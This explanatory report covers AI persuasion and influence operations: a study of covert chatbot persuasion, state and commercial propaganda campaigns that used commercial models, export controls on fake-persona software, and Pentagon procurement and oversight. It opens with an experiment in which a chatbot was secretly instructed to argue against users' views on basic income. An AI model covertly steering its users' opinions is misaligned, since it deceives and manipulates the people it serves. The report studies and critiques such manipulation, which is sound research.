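*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested whether a chatbot could change people's views while they used it for their own purposes. The researchers recruited registered voters in three US states to use a chatbot that could search the web, read files and speak. After four weeks, they randomly divided 3,160 of these voters into groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody, whenever the conversation offered a natural opening. The others used an ordinary version, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

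The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how widely opinions vary from person to person), while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert campaign would have shifted about 1% of voters, which could be due to chance, and the open conversation would have shifted 21%.

Part of the trouble was reach. After five weeks only a third of the targets had come across the subject at all. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but 40% of the group still never encountered it. To estimate the effect on people who did hear the argument, they divided the overall effect by the increase in the share of people who heard it:

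0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is still only a fifth of the open conversation's effect, so reach can't fully explain the difference. The covert conversations also contained less about basic income. Sentences that mentioned it totaled about 54 words in a typical covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

The same two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, were more persuasive in a separate survey, where one conversation shifted views on basic income by 0.56 and 0.82 standard deviations respectively. When Velez and colleagues paid participants to discuss social media with their usual chatbot, a favourable slant moved opinions by 0.17, of which 0.10 remained three weeks later. A hidden slant can evidently change opinions when the user is already talking about the subject.

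The company that runs a popular chatbot has far more of people's attention than an army with fake accounts, but it would still struggle to persuade them secretly. People in the covert group were more likely to say that the chatbot was biased or trying to persuade them, and they were less willing to keep using it or recommend it, which a business has an obvious reason to avoid.

A determined government or company could do more than the experiment tested, because the chatbot had instructions to be restrained and had not been trained for persuasion. But the researchers also paid people to hold ten conversations a week and picked an issue on which few Americans have firm views, both of which should have made persuasion easier.

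### What state campaigns achieved

The American network that Meta and Twitter removed in 2022 had even more trouble getting attention. *Unheard Voice* (2022), by the Stanford Internet Observatory and Graphika, a company that investigates influence operations, found that the network's average tweet received 0.49 likes and 0.02 retweets. Only 19% of the covert accounts had more than 1,000 followers. Two accounts that openly declared their connection to the US military were more popular than any of the covert ones in Twitter's data. The network's embarrassing exposure led the Pentagon to review its covert online work.

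The effect of the Pentagon's campaign against Chinese vaccines is harder to determine. Reuters found at least 300 accounts on X that matched former officials' descriptions of the operation in the Philippines. The campaign began there in 2020, spread to Central Asia and the Middle East, and ended in 2021. For Muslim audiences, it played on the fear that the vaccines contained pork gelatine. Vaccination in the Philippines started slowly, but doses were scarce, and a scare over a dengue vaccine in 2017 had already made many parents distrustful. Nobody has shown how many people refused a vaccine because of the American posts. If the campaign worked, it probably did so by feeding an existing fear, which takes little skill in argument.

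Both campaigns began before good language models were widely available. In *Generative propaganda* (2025), Wack, Ehrett and colleagues examined a website with ties to Russia before and after it started using generative AI. AI saved the propagandists work, and the site published more articles on a wider range of subjects. Readers in a survey experiment found the newer articles about as persuasive as the old ones.

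Producing more content has often failed to bring more readers. In May 2024 OpenAI described five campaigns that had used its models and rated none above 2 on the Brookings Institution's Breakout Scale, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). The scale runs from 1, for a campaign confined to its own accounts on one platform, to 6, for one that provokes a policy response or calls for violence. Ben Nimmo, who led the investigation, said the operators still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it", Michigan Public (2024) reported.

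Many later campaigns did no better. The main X account of a Russian operation known as Stop News had 172 followers in August 2025, according to OpenAI (2025). Its YouTube channel recorded about 255,000 views, but OpenAI found no sign that other people had shared the videos or news outlets had cited them. OpenAI also reported that the Chinese contractor's posts about data centres and electricity bills gained little genuine engagement, and it put a second Chinese campaign, against American tariffs and technology policy, in category 1. Graphika's *Cheap Tricks* also describes AI campaigns of varying quality, some of which mass-produce repetitive, provocative posts that hardly anyone reacts to.

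A more elaborate Russian campaign did slightly better. It promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts with a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) reports that 34 of 36 articles in a sample from the institute's website were copies of other people's work. Typical posts got few views, but the campaign's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the campaign at the low end of category 3.

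In October 2026, OpenAI reported its first two high-impact cases. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks to influence Western media* (Johnson, 2026) gives their scores as 4 and 5. The Iranian operation placed nearly 100 articles with real news outlets under the names of invented journalists, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* (2026). The operation used ChatGPT to edit the articles and offer them to editors.

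The Russian operation, which scored 5, set up a fake research centre in Latin America to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that the centre recruited local people who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. These recruits seem to have written much of the centre's published research themselves. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to a superior, though they also used it to forge leaks, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

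These two cases show that state campaigns can reach people. They are much weaker evidence that persuasive AI was responsible, since the campaigns relied on the audiences of established outlets and the credibility of real researchers. The scale also measures how far a message spreads, not whether readers believed it.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports similar results for campaigns that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Most of the content drew little or no genuine response, and the widest reach came through state media. In the Central African Republic, for example, a Russian-speaking operator used Claude to help produce daily propaganda for Radio Lengo Songo, a station that investigators say the Russian mercenary company Wagner created in 2017. Anthropic put this operation in category 4. The station could already broadcast to the public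 without Claude's help.

A private operation reached far fewer people despite producing much more content. A French advertising agency used Claude to run about 70 false news sites, with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, and over 250 accounts to comment on them. The agency seemed to change its political positions to suit whoever was paying. Anthropic rated the operation category 2 and found no evidence that a government was directing it.

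AI companies see only the campaigns that use their own models, so a campaign that runs a freely available model on its own computers would not appear in any of these reports. The most successful operations may therefore be missing, as may many complete failures. Anthropic also points out that it may close an account before the operation has had time to find an audience.

### Why a better argument may not help

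A persuasive model can still serve an ineffective campaign, because a message has to pass several hurdles before its quality matters:

people persuaded = people who see it × share who stay for the argument × share of those who change their minds

Suppose a network of fake accounts shows a message to 50,000 people, 2% of them stay to talk, and the model persuades 10% of those, or 100 people. A model that was 50% more persuasive would persuade 150. A dull radio programme with 500,000 listeners, a fifth of whom pay attention, would persuade 1,000 people if it convinced only 1% of those paying attention.

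The experiments that make AI look most powerful pay people to take part, which removes the first two hurdles. Real campaigns must clear them some other way, and the quality of the text is seldom enough. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) concludes that AI-written content was not the decisive factor in how much engagement posts got, and that the popularity of the accounts probably mattered more. Popular accounts take years to build or money to buy, and platforms can remove them quickly.

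Much of the useful spending is therefore outside AI. Russia already owned broadcasters, and the Pentagon has reached tens of millions of people by paying for ordinary advertisements. Advertisers and platforms have a similar advantage over most armies because they can show a slightly better message to people who are already looking at the screen, as Meta did with AdLlama.

Propagandists also have reasons to choose tools that look impressive over tools that persuade. An Istanbul company built a platform to manipulate elections in Malaysia. It had about a thousand fake accounts and a setting for how many fake views each target should receive. Anthropic saw a request for a million fake views on the prime minister's account. Fake views don't persuade anyone directly, but they might make a politician look popular or satisfy a client who wants to see results. Such a client, like the Chinese offices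 that count comments, gives developers little reason to work on better arguments.

Reach matters less when the audience is very small. An operator has to convince only one editor to get a forged letter into a newspaper, or fool only one garrison with a cloned voice. The operator can spend hours on each person, and a model's ability to hold a convincing conversation could matter much more than it does in a crowd of fake accounts. Public experiments have examined this kind of persuasion much less than they have examined effects on mass opinion.

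## Whether export controls reach persuasion technology

Private firms supply many of the systems that governments use for influence operations, so export controls might limit their spread. Most of these controls list goods, software and know-how by their technical features. An exporter whose product matches an entry applies for a licence. Officials then consider the buyer and the likely use, and may refuse the licence or attach conditions.

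According to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, export control lists can cover AI software that is "specially designed or modified" for a listed item, and know-how "required" for the item to reach the performance level at which it is controlled. A general language model usually meets neither condition because it wasn't made for a listed item. Software and information already in the public domain are generally exempt.

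Other rules restrict sales to a particular buyer (end-user rules) or for a particular purpose, such as building missiles (end-use rules), even if the product isn't on any list. According to CSET, the American end-use rules count a high probability of a forbidden use as knowledge, so an exporter can't escape them by avoiding the facts. Officials can also tell a company that a particular sale needs a licence. These rules cover far more products than a list does, but they work only if somebody finds out what the buyer intends.

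Software is harder to control than physical goods because it can be sent abroad over the internet without passing through customs. The software may not even need to leave the country. *Export Controls and Spyware* (Bromley and Maletta, 2025) describes vendors that let foreign customers use surveillance tools online without downloading them, and governments are still working out how licensing should apply to this. Know-how is even harder to control, since an adviser can travel abroad and share it from memory.

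### One invented product under four sets of rules

Suppose a company sells a system called Chorus to the interior ministry of a country that is under no sanctions. One part collects citizens' public posts, adds purchased data and groups people by their grievances. Another runs 500 false accounts and hides the links between them from social media platforms. A third writes the accounts' posts, using a freely available language model that the company has post-trained to persuade. Two employees spend three months at the ministry teaching its staff to use the system.

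The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of 42 countries, including Russia and the United States, that agree on common export control lists and apply them through their own laws. Since 2012 they have added five categories of surveillance tool. The category for intrusion software covers systems that deliver or control programs built to get past a device's defences and take or change its data. Chorus avoids detection by a platform's moderators, but it doesn't break into anyone's phone.

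The category for internet surveillance systems seems closer because it covers equipment that maps the relationships between people, but that equipment analyses traffic as it passes through a network, whereas Chorus reads web pages. The category also exempts systems specially designed for marketing, so a firm that had adapted an advertising product would have another reason to argue that it didn't need a licence.

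Chorus might need a licence if it also searched records that telephone companies give to the police, because a category added in 2019 covers some software for analysing such records. It might also need one for its encryption, which is unrelated to persuasion.

**The EU dual-use regulation** includes the Wassenaar categories and adds a rule for unlisted "cyber-surveillance items". These are dual-use items specially designed for the covert surveillance of people by monitoring, extracting, collecting or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Under Article 5, a company needs a licence to export such an item if the authorities tell it that the buyer may intend to use the item for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or humanitarian law. If the company's own checks reveal such an intention, it must tell the authorities, who then decide whether to require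 a licence.

This definition fits Chorus badly. Surveillance collects information from people, while the false accounts and the writing software send information to them. The audience software collects data, but Bromley and Maletta class social media analytics as overt surveillance, which most governments have declined to control. The best argument for requiring a licence is probably that someone can use a false persona to join a private chat group and record what its members say, though the company could reply that it designed the personas for posting rather than spying.

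Even for ordinary surveillance tools, Article 5 has seen little use. Bromley and Maletta found no reports of a government telling an exporter to apply for a licence under it, or of an exporter notifying a government. But member states can act alone, as Germany and Spain did when they added systems for storing communications data to their national lists. In September 2025 the EU also put items on its common list that the international groups had not agreed on. Wassenaar, one of those groups, decides by consensus, so Russia can block a new category there.

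The US Commerce Department's rules apply to Chorus if the seller is American, but an unlisted product can go to most countries without a licence. The sale would need a licence if the ministry were on the department's Entity List of restricted buyers, or if the department told the company that one was required. Since 2020 officials have been able to consider human rights when they review an application for any item, but this doesn't help much with Chorus because the company has no reason to apply.

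Congress created a more promising power in December 2022. CSET explains that the department may now restrict Americans' support for any foreign "military, security, or intelligence service", even when the software they use is foreign or open source. Such a rule could cover the two trainers even though anyone can download the language model. The department proposed rules under this power in July 2024, but the Biden administration left office without making them final.

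**The US arms regulations**, which the State Department administers, require approval for a "defense service". This includes helping foreigners develop, produce or use an item on the US Munitions List, but Chorus doesn't obviously belong on that list. The definition also includes training foreign military units and giving them military advice, whether or not a listed item is involved. If the two employees taught the country's army to demoralise rebels with the false accounts, the course might need approval even though the software did not. Teaching the interior ministry's press office probably would not need approval, though this would be less clear if the ministry commanded an armed gendarmerie.

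The company could probably sell Chorus legally from Paris or New York without a licence. Telephone records, encryption and military training are the features most likely to change that, and they have little to do with how well the system persuades.

### What Brittany Kaiser told Parliament

One well-known claim suggests that persuasion methods were once more strictly controlled. In April 2018 Brittany Kaiser, a former Cambridge Analytica executive, told a committee of British MPs about SCL's target audience analysis. The technology news site DIGIT quotes Kaiser as saying that the method "was considered a weapon, weapons-grade communications tactics", and that the company therefore had to tell the British government before using it in another country. Kaiser said this was the case before 2015.

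No licence, refusal or list entry that supports Kaiser's claim has become public. The Wassenaar lists of the time covered encryption, phone interception, internet surveillance and intrusion software, none of which resembles audience analysis such as interviewing villagers about whom they trust. According to Bromley and Maletta, Britain publishes its licensing data in enough detail for outsiders to identify licences for spyware. However, the data had no category where a licence for audience analysis would naturally appear. Kaiser joined the company only around the end of 2014, so she may have been repeating what colleagues had told her.

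The claim could still be partly true. Telling a government about a project is different from applying for an export licence. SCL had security clearance and had received classified information about Helmand in Afghanistan, so a defence contract might have required it to give notice before using related work elsewhere. This is only a guess, but it would fit Kaiser's words better than an export control does. A sale to a country under an arms embargo might also have needed permission. Neither would mean that Britain treated persuasion methods in general as weapons.

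### Model weights and personal data

Governments could instead control what a system like Chorus is made from. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department published a rule requiring licences to export the weights (the numbers that store what a model has learned) of the most powerful AI models. The rule covered models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations, but exempted any whose developers had published the weights. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

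The rule would have done little about persuasion anyway, because persuasion training helps small models most. For the smaller Llama in the UK AI Security Institute's experiments, a common approximation of the computing power that went into training is

6 × parameters × units of text = 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 7 × 10²³ operations

That is about 140 times below the threshold, and Meta had already published the weights.

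Cremean (2025) argues in *AI Export Controls* that many controls on AI software would be ineffective, and that this is why American agencies have imposed so few. US law requires agencies to consider how far other countries have developed an emerging technology, how a control would affect American developers, and whether it would limit the technology's spread before they add it to the control list. All three factors weigh against controlling persuasive language models, because China has strong models of its own, American companies sell writing tools to advertisers all over the world, and nobody can recall published weights. Controls on persona software would harm American developers less, since few American businesses depend on exporting it.

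The United States has gone further in restricting the data that audience models need. Since April 2025, a Justice Department rule has barred Americans from selling bulk sensitive data about Americans to China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or to people and companies closely tied to them. The threshold for bulk data is 1,000 devices for precise location and 100,000 people for linked identifiers, such as a phone number and an advertising ID. A separate 2024 law bars data brokers from selling any amount of Americans' sensitive data to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia.

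These rules would make it harder for a company like GoLaxy to buy a list of American voters' phones and movements. They would not stop it from copying biographies from Wikidata, as one of its specifications proposed, because the Justice Department rule excludes data that is widely available to the public. The rules also protect only Americans, so an American broker could still sell data to another country's interior ministry about that country's own citizens, who often have the most to fear from it.

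### What the spyware controls achieved

Spyware is the closest precedent, because it is also software that private firms sell to governments for secret use. Bromley and Maletta counted 43 spyware makers in 18 countries, more than half of them in India, Israel and Italy. Such a small industry should be fairly easy to regulate.

Licensing has stopped some sales. In 2022 EU governments reported 288 applications to export surveillance tools, and 37 refusals:

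37 ÷ 288 ≈ 13%

This rate is rough because only 14 member states supplied data and some of the refusals may concern earlier applications. Three-quarters of the applications were for equipment that intercepts or jams mobile phones, and only 20 were for intrusion software. Some companies probably never apply to sell to the worst governments, so the controls may prevent more sales than those refused.

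A licence can also give official approval to a harmful sale. Greece admitted licensing the export of the Predator spyware to Madagascar, according to a press report that Bromley and Maletta cite. Coda Story reports that, by the Campaign Against Arms Trade's count, Britain has since 2015 licensed the export of $99 million of equipment for hacking telecommunications to dozens of countries. In several cases the customers were authoritarian governments.

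Firms can also move to avoid export controls. After Wassenaar members agreed to control intrusion software, FinFisher, the maker of the FinSpy spyware, reportedly shifted its intrusion software work to offices in countries outside the group. Other firms stayed and complied. One European producer of surveillance systems saw an advantage in the controls, because its government might give a licensed company more political and economic support.

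American blacklisting had a stronger effect. The Commerce Department put the Israeli spyware firms NSO Group and Candiru on its Entity List in November 2021, and added companies in the Intellexa group, which sells Predator, in 2023. In 2024 the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on people and companies linked to Intellexa. Bromley and Maletta write that these measures are widely credited with a significant impact, and a year after its listing NSO was reportedly taking drastic steps to survive. The United States was also limiting its own purchases of spyware and denying visas to people involved in its misuse, so the impact can't be attributed to the blacklist alone.

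Governments have also used sanctions against influence firms, with less obvious success. The EU sanctioned two Russian companies, Social Design Agency and Structura, in July 2023 for running a network of fake news sites, and the US Treasury did the same in March 2024. Six months later the campaign still had websites, and the US Justice Department seized 32 of them. The two companies worked for the Russian government and could manage without American investors or customers, whereas NSO needed foreign buyers and credit. Sanctions would therefore probably hurt a commercial seller such as Team Jorge or STOIC much more than a contractor that works only for its own government.

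### Could a control on persuasion work?

The best case is for a narrow new control on software specially designed to run many false accounts while concealing their shared operator from the platform. That would cover Russia's Meliorator, Team Jorge's AIMS and the false accounts in Chorus, but not ordinary advertising tools. It would also extend to Israel, which is not a Wassenaar member but applies the group's dual-use list.

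A control on persona software would follow the reasoning behind the spyware controls. Access Now, a digital rights group, judged two of the Wassenaar surveillance categories to be narrow because the tools they covered had only one purpose. Persona software comes close to having only one, though police use false identities in investigations and researchers use them to test whether platforms can detect bots. Security researchers complained that the original intrusion software category might cover their work, and in 2017 the Wassenaar members added exemptions for reporting software flaws and responding to attacks. A persona control would need similar exemptions.

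Persuasiveness has no such definition. An official can check whether a program hides its accounts from a platform, but how persuasive a model is depends on the issue, the audience and the instructions it receives. If the law set a limit of, say, ten points of opinion change, whether a model exceeded it would depend on the test and could change with the developer's next update.

Open models are a serious objection to controlling the software that writes posts, but a weaker objection to controlling false accounts. A ministry can download a language model for free and still want a supplier to keep 500 false accounts active. It could instead hire programmers to build the whole system, as GoLaxy did with a state institute. A control would therefore most delay governments with money but little technical skill.

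A broad rule would also threaten free expression. If advising foreigners on persuasion needed a licence, an American consultant would need the government's permission to help a foreign opposition party with its leaflets. Past controls on encryption are a warning. Digitale Gesellschaft's *Uncontrolled Surveillance* (2014), which favours updating controls on surveillance technology, describes the long struggle in the 1990s to loosen rules that initially treated encryption as a munition. Services that hide a user's connection raise the same problem, because dissidents need them as much as the operators of false accounts do.

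CSET argues that rules on what Americans do for particular foreign clients avoid the constitutional problem of censorship in advance, because they restrict an activity and leave people free to publish software and information. This argument is convincing for an activity like running false accounts for a secret police force, but less so for writing a speech. A rule limited to foreign security services and hidden accounts would avoid most of this difficulty.

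The hardest objection to answer is that the governments that issue export licences also want the tools. US Central Command bought persona software in 2010, and US Special Operations Command has since asked for far more capable systems. Israel's government would decide whether STOIC could export its services, but an Israeli ministry reportedly paid the firm for a campaign. A European Parliament inquiry found that some EU governments had used spyware against their political opponents, which gives reason to doubt that they would license it responsibly.

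Such governments might still support an export control, since it would keep the tools from rivals without limiting what the governments themselves could buy. It would slow the spread of persona software to countries that cannot build it and reduce the foreign sales that help pay for the next version. But it would not affect domestic research grants and development contracts, which are more likely to create new capabilities.

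## What procurement rules, military law and suppliers' terms restrain

A government that buys persuasion software for its own use is bound by its own laws and any conditions the supplier gets into the contract, but it needs no export licence. Suppose US Special Operations Command tries to buy the system it described in 2025, in which language models read foreign discussions, write replies and rehearse campaigns on simulated populations. The command would have to circulate a request, sign a contract, accept or remove the supplier's terms, and get a campaign approved. The public usually learns less at each step than at the one before.

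### The request and the ban on propaganda at home

No law stops the command from asking for AI persuasion technology. The main limit on American military propaganda is where it can be aimed. Section 2241a of Title 10, the part of federal law that governs the armed forces, bars the Pentagon from spending money on "publicity or propaganda purposes within the United States" unless another law specifically authorises it. The section doesn't mention any kind of software, so the Pentagon can legally buy a program to use on readers in Niger even if using it on voters in Ohio would be illegal.

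Americans may still see messages meant only for foreigners. Congress evidently expected some exposure, since the U.S. Code's *Principal Information Operations Advisor* requires a senior Pentagon official to run a process to "mitigate the risk of potential exposure of United States persons" to such messages. DiResta (2026), in *Fewer Bots, More Ads*, links the Pentagon to seven news sites, one of which covers space and publishes in English.

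The domestic ban is also narrower than it sounds. In August 2026 a Washington Post investigation, also published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Pentagon secretly installs military influencers in civilian roles* (2026), reported that the Pentagon had given undisclosed positions to several conservative veterans with large online followings. They kept praising the defence secretary and attacking critics without mentioning these positions. Whether this breaks the ban probably depends on whether the government paid for or directed what they wrote. One of them says no government source has ever paid him for his writing. In 2009 GAO, the audit office of Congress, cleared an earlier programme that gave special briefings to retired officers who worked as television analysts. GAO can report violations but has no power to remove online posts.

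Outsiders often learn the most at the request stage. The command's 2025 request became public because The Intercept obtained it, long before anyone had to decide whether the system was legal to use.

### Ordinary contracts and other transactions

If the command uses an ordinary contract, it generally has to advertise the work, state its criteria for judging bids, and follow them. A losing company can file a protest with GAO. The protest makes the command explain its choice and usually delays the work. Unless the contract is secret, it also appears in the federal database.

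The Pentagon can avoid most of this by using an "other transaction", a type of agreement Congress allows for research and prototypes. The two sides can negotiate nearly every term, including who owns the software and what the company must report. GAO generally hears complaints only about whether the agency had the right to use this kind of agreement, not about who won. The company's proposal and technical plans can be exempt from freedom of information requests for five years. If the company won the prototype agreement in a competition and completed the prototype successfully, the Pentagon can order full production without a second competition.

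A persona system could therefore go from a short proposal to routine use with a single competition and very little on the public record. Senior officials must approve the largest agreements and decide whether they are a sensible way to buy a prototype, but nobody has to check whether the prototype is dangerously persuasive.

AI firms' preferences give supporters of these agreements a good reason to want more of them. Bowne (2023), in *Attracting Commercial Artificial Intelligence Firms to Support National Security Through Collaborative Contracts*, surveyed and interviewed people who run AI firms. The firms saw the Pentagon as an attractive customer despite its contract rules, which Bowne ranks among the biggest obstacles to working with it. They preferred agreements they could negotiate and revise as the work went on, and disliked fixed requirements and unfamiliar regulations. People who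 agree to answer questions about the Pentagon are probably more interested in it than most, so the obstacles may be larger than the survey suggests.

If Bowne is right, ordinary procurement rules unintentionally slow the development of military persuasion software. They discourage the companies that are best at AI, and they delay programs that detect propaganda as much as programs that write it. Replacing these rules with other transaction agreements would give armed forces more influence over what AI companies build, but would also remove some public scrutiny.

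### Rules written for AI

The White House's rules on buying AI mostly exclude purchases of persuasion technology. An April 2025 memo from its budget office directs agencies to encourage competition, protect government data and avoid depending on one supplier. For AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, agencies must also include terms on testing and monitoring in the contract. The memo does not cover national security systems, a legal category that includes systems used for intelligence, for commanding forces, and for work critical to a military mission. A program for influencing a foreign population would almost certainly fall into that category. The memo's safeguards are therefore stronger for some low-risk purchases, such as a chatbot that helps officers with travel claims, than for influence programs.

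A July 2025 executive order has a similar gap. It requires the language models that agencies buy to be "truth-seeking" and politically neutral, but allows exceptions for national security systems.

The Pentagon also has principles for responsible AI, adopted in 2020. Its AI is supposed to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Roughly, this means that people use it with care, limit unintended bias, understand how it works, test it, and can switch it off. None of these principles forbids deception. A program that spread false rumours among foreign villagers could satisfy all five if officers supervised it closely and it spread only the rumours they intended. When Special Operations Command answered criticism of its 2025 request by citing its responsible AI framework, it was promising human control, which is little assurance that the messages would be true.

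In January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Under such a clause, a supplier can't refuse a use that the law allows.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that the whole government can buy from, proposed something similar in March 2026. Its draft clause would require suppliers to license their AI for any lawful government purpose and prevent the AI from refusing requests because of the supplier's own policies. The clause binds nobody unless GSA writes it into contracts, but it would then apply to civilian offices such as the State Department, whose embassies now have orders to fight foreign propaganda.

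### What suppliers forbid

When an agency buys commercial software, it normally accepts the seller's standard licence if it is consistent with federal law. An officer who orders a general language model may therefore also be agreeing to the company's usage policy.

Companies' published policies would rule out much of what Special Operations Command wanted. Anthropic's policy bans influence operations on behalf of governments. In 2024 the company made exceptions that let selected agencies use its model Claude to analyse foreign intelligence, but it kept its ban on disinformation campaigns. OpenAI's October 2025 policy forbids interference in elections at home or abroad, and requires the company's approval for national security and intelligence work. Google's policy forbids users to deceive people by passing off AI-written text as a person's own work, as false personas do, but Google may make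 exceptions where the public benefit outweighs the harm. xAI's policy is shorter and relies more on general requirements to obey the law and avoid harming people.

But these are the terms for ordinary customers, and a government can negotiate its own. By early 2026 Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work. Bot Mutiny's summary of a later court opinion mentions two prohibitions the company kept, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. OpenAI's February 2026 agreement with the Pentagon also set limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and automating high-stakes decisions. xAI accepted any lawful use of its model Grok on classified systems. None of the known limits clearly covers propaganda aimed at foreigners. Other limits may exist, since the full contracts are not public. However, no supplier is known to have fought the Pentagon over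 influence work.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The dispute that did occur shows that a supplier can lose the department's business by refusing its terms. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company refused on 26 February. On 3 March, Hegseth formally declared that using Claude in the department's systems was a significant supply chain risk. On 6 March, the department's chief information officer ordered the removal of Anthropic's products within 180 days.

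Hegseth had made the designations under two different laws, and two courts reached opposite conclusions. In August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one of them as "unlawful retaliation". Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that Lin found no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products. She also blocked President Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic and an order that would have stopped military contractors from doing any business with it.

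On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), the majority found Hegseth's decision reasonable, rejected the claim of retaliation, and took seriously the danger that a heavily restricted model might shut down during a military operation. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and the court had not decided on the request by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant it, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

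Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Pentagon's position is that elected governments and courts should decide what an army may do, and that commanders can't plan around a supplier's private rules. The worry about planning is reasonable for weapons or logistics in the middle of a battle, but less convincing for influence work, where a program that stops writing replies for an afternoon rarely puts soldiers in danger.

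The dispute could still deter smaller companies from objecting to writing propaganda. Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in lost business. And because Congress has made clandestine influence abroad lawful in many circumstances, an "any lawful use" clause would usually require a company to permit it.

Even a firm that kept refusing might not delay the technology much, because the command could turn to a competitor or a freely available model. Refusal would have more effect if the government wanted the company's own engineers to train a model to persuade, since a licence to use a model does not oblige anyone to do that work. But all the leading companies would probably have to refuse, and they have not agreed even on the uses that Anthropic rejected.

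### How the military gets permission

The military can use a finished system only in an approved campaign. In December 2019 Congress affirmed that the military may conduct clandestine operations in the "information environment", including to influence people in places where there is no fighting. The U.S. Code defines these as secret operations, authorised by the president or the defence secretary, that the military intends not to acknowledge publicly.

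The same law classes them as "traditional military activity", which takes them out of the legal definition of covert action, the category used for the CIA's secret operations. The president must make a written finding for each covert action, and the law forbids any that is meant to influence American public opinion or politics. A military campaign that uses the same fake accounts and messages as a CIA operation needs no such finding, and only other laws protect Americans from it.

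According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, the rules for intelligence agencies emphasise telling Congress about their operations beforehand, while the Pentagon generally reports secret military operations after they have begun.

The Pentagon must notify the congressional defence committees within 48 hours of starting a new influence plan or changing the scope of an existing one. The notice must describe the plan's aims, intended audience, methods, participants, cost and expected duration. The defence secretary must also brief the committees every quarter on significant operations, including all clandestine ones, and report once a year on every influence plan. The 2019 act requires a separate annual report on the military's web operations centre, which is listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Reports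 or Studies mandated in the FY2020 National Defense Authorization Act*.

The formal oversight is extensive, but the committees cannot veto a plan in those 48 hours, and the public normally sees none of it. The notices also cover campaigns, not purchases. If a unit replaced twenty writers with a language model but kept the same aims and audience, it could argue that the scope had not changed. The committees might then not learn about the model until the annual report, if at all.

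Congress can still cut off funding, although that has not always worked either. In 2014 it nominally ended funding for a network of foreign-language news sites run by Special Operations Command, but DiResta writes that the sites appeared to survive under new names.

Informal oversight has probably become harder. In late 2025 Hegseth barred military officials from speaking to Congress without approval from the department's legislative office, according to The Daily Beast. The department must still submit its required reports, but committees often learn what to ask from officers willing to talk.

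One part of the 2019 law could even speed up development. It requires the Pentagon to name an office that measures the effects of information operations and is independent of the people who run them. Good measurement would expose campaigns that persuade nobody, which might save money and embarrassment. It would also give developers the data on people's reactions they need to train a more persuasive model.

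### The 2022 review

Before 2019, the Pentagon needed the American embassy's approval to run a psychological operation in a country in peacetime. *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* (2024), a Reuters investigation carried by Interaksyon, reports that Defence Secretary Mark Esper weakened this rule with a secret order in 2019. The order gave competition with China and Russia the same priority as active combat, which let commanders bypass the State Department. Woodruff Swan and Seligman (2021) also describe Esper giving diplomats less time to comment, but date the change to the last months of the Trump administration. They may be describing a later change, or the same change as officials remembered it.

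The change soon mattered, when the military went ahead with the campaign against Chinese vaccines over the objections of at least six senior diplomats. In the summer of 2020, Facebook warned the Pentagon that its staff had easily identified the fake accounts, which broke the company's rules. The military asked Facebook to leave them up, saying that many were for counterterrorism, and promised to stop posting about Covid, but it did not stop. The Biden White House ordered an end to the anti-vaccine messages in spring 2021, but some deceptive posts continued into the summer.

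An internal review began in late 2021. In September 2022, after researchers exposed a network of accounts that Central Command had operated, Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's policy chief, gave military commands about a month to report fully on their online psychological operations. According to The Hill's *Pentagon orders audit of clandestine information warfare*, the White House, the State Department and some Pentagon officials had raised concerns about the tactics.

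The public knows the results mainly from what officials told reporters. The Pentagon withdrew parts of Esper's order and again required commanders to work closely with diplomats in the countries concerned. It also restricted psychological operations that send "broad population messaging". The audit found that officers had too little control over contractors. It also faulted the main contractor, General Dynamics IT, for doing too little to hide who was behind the accounts, but correcting that would improve concealment and do little to restrain the operations. In February 2024 General Dynamics IT won a $493 million contract to continue providing clandestine influence services.

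Practice did change, in that the seven news sites DiResta traced appear to reach readers through paid advertisements instead of fake personas. General Dynamics IT was advertising all seven through Google. Most of the claims DiResta checked on one of the sites were accurate, though the site chose and framed its stories to make China look bad.

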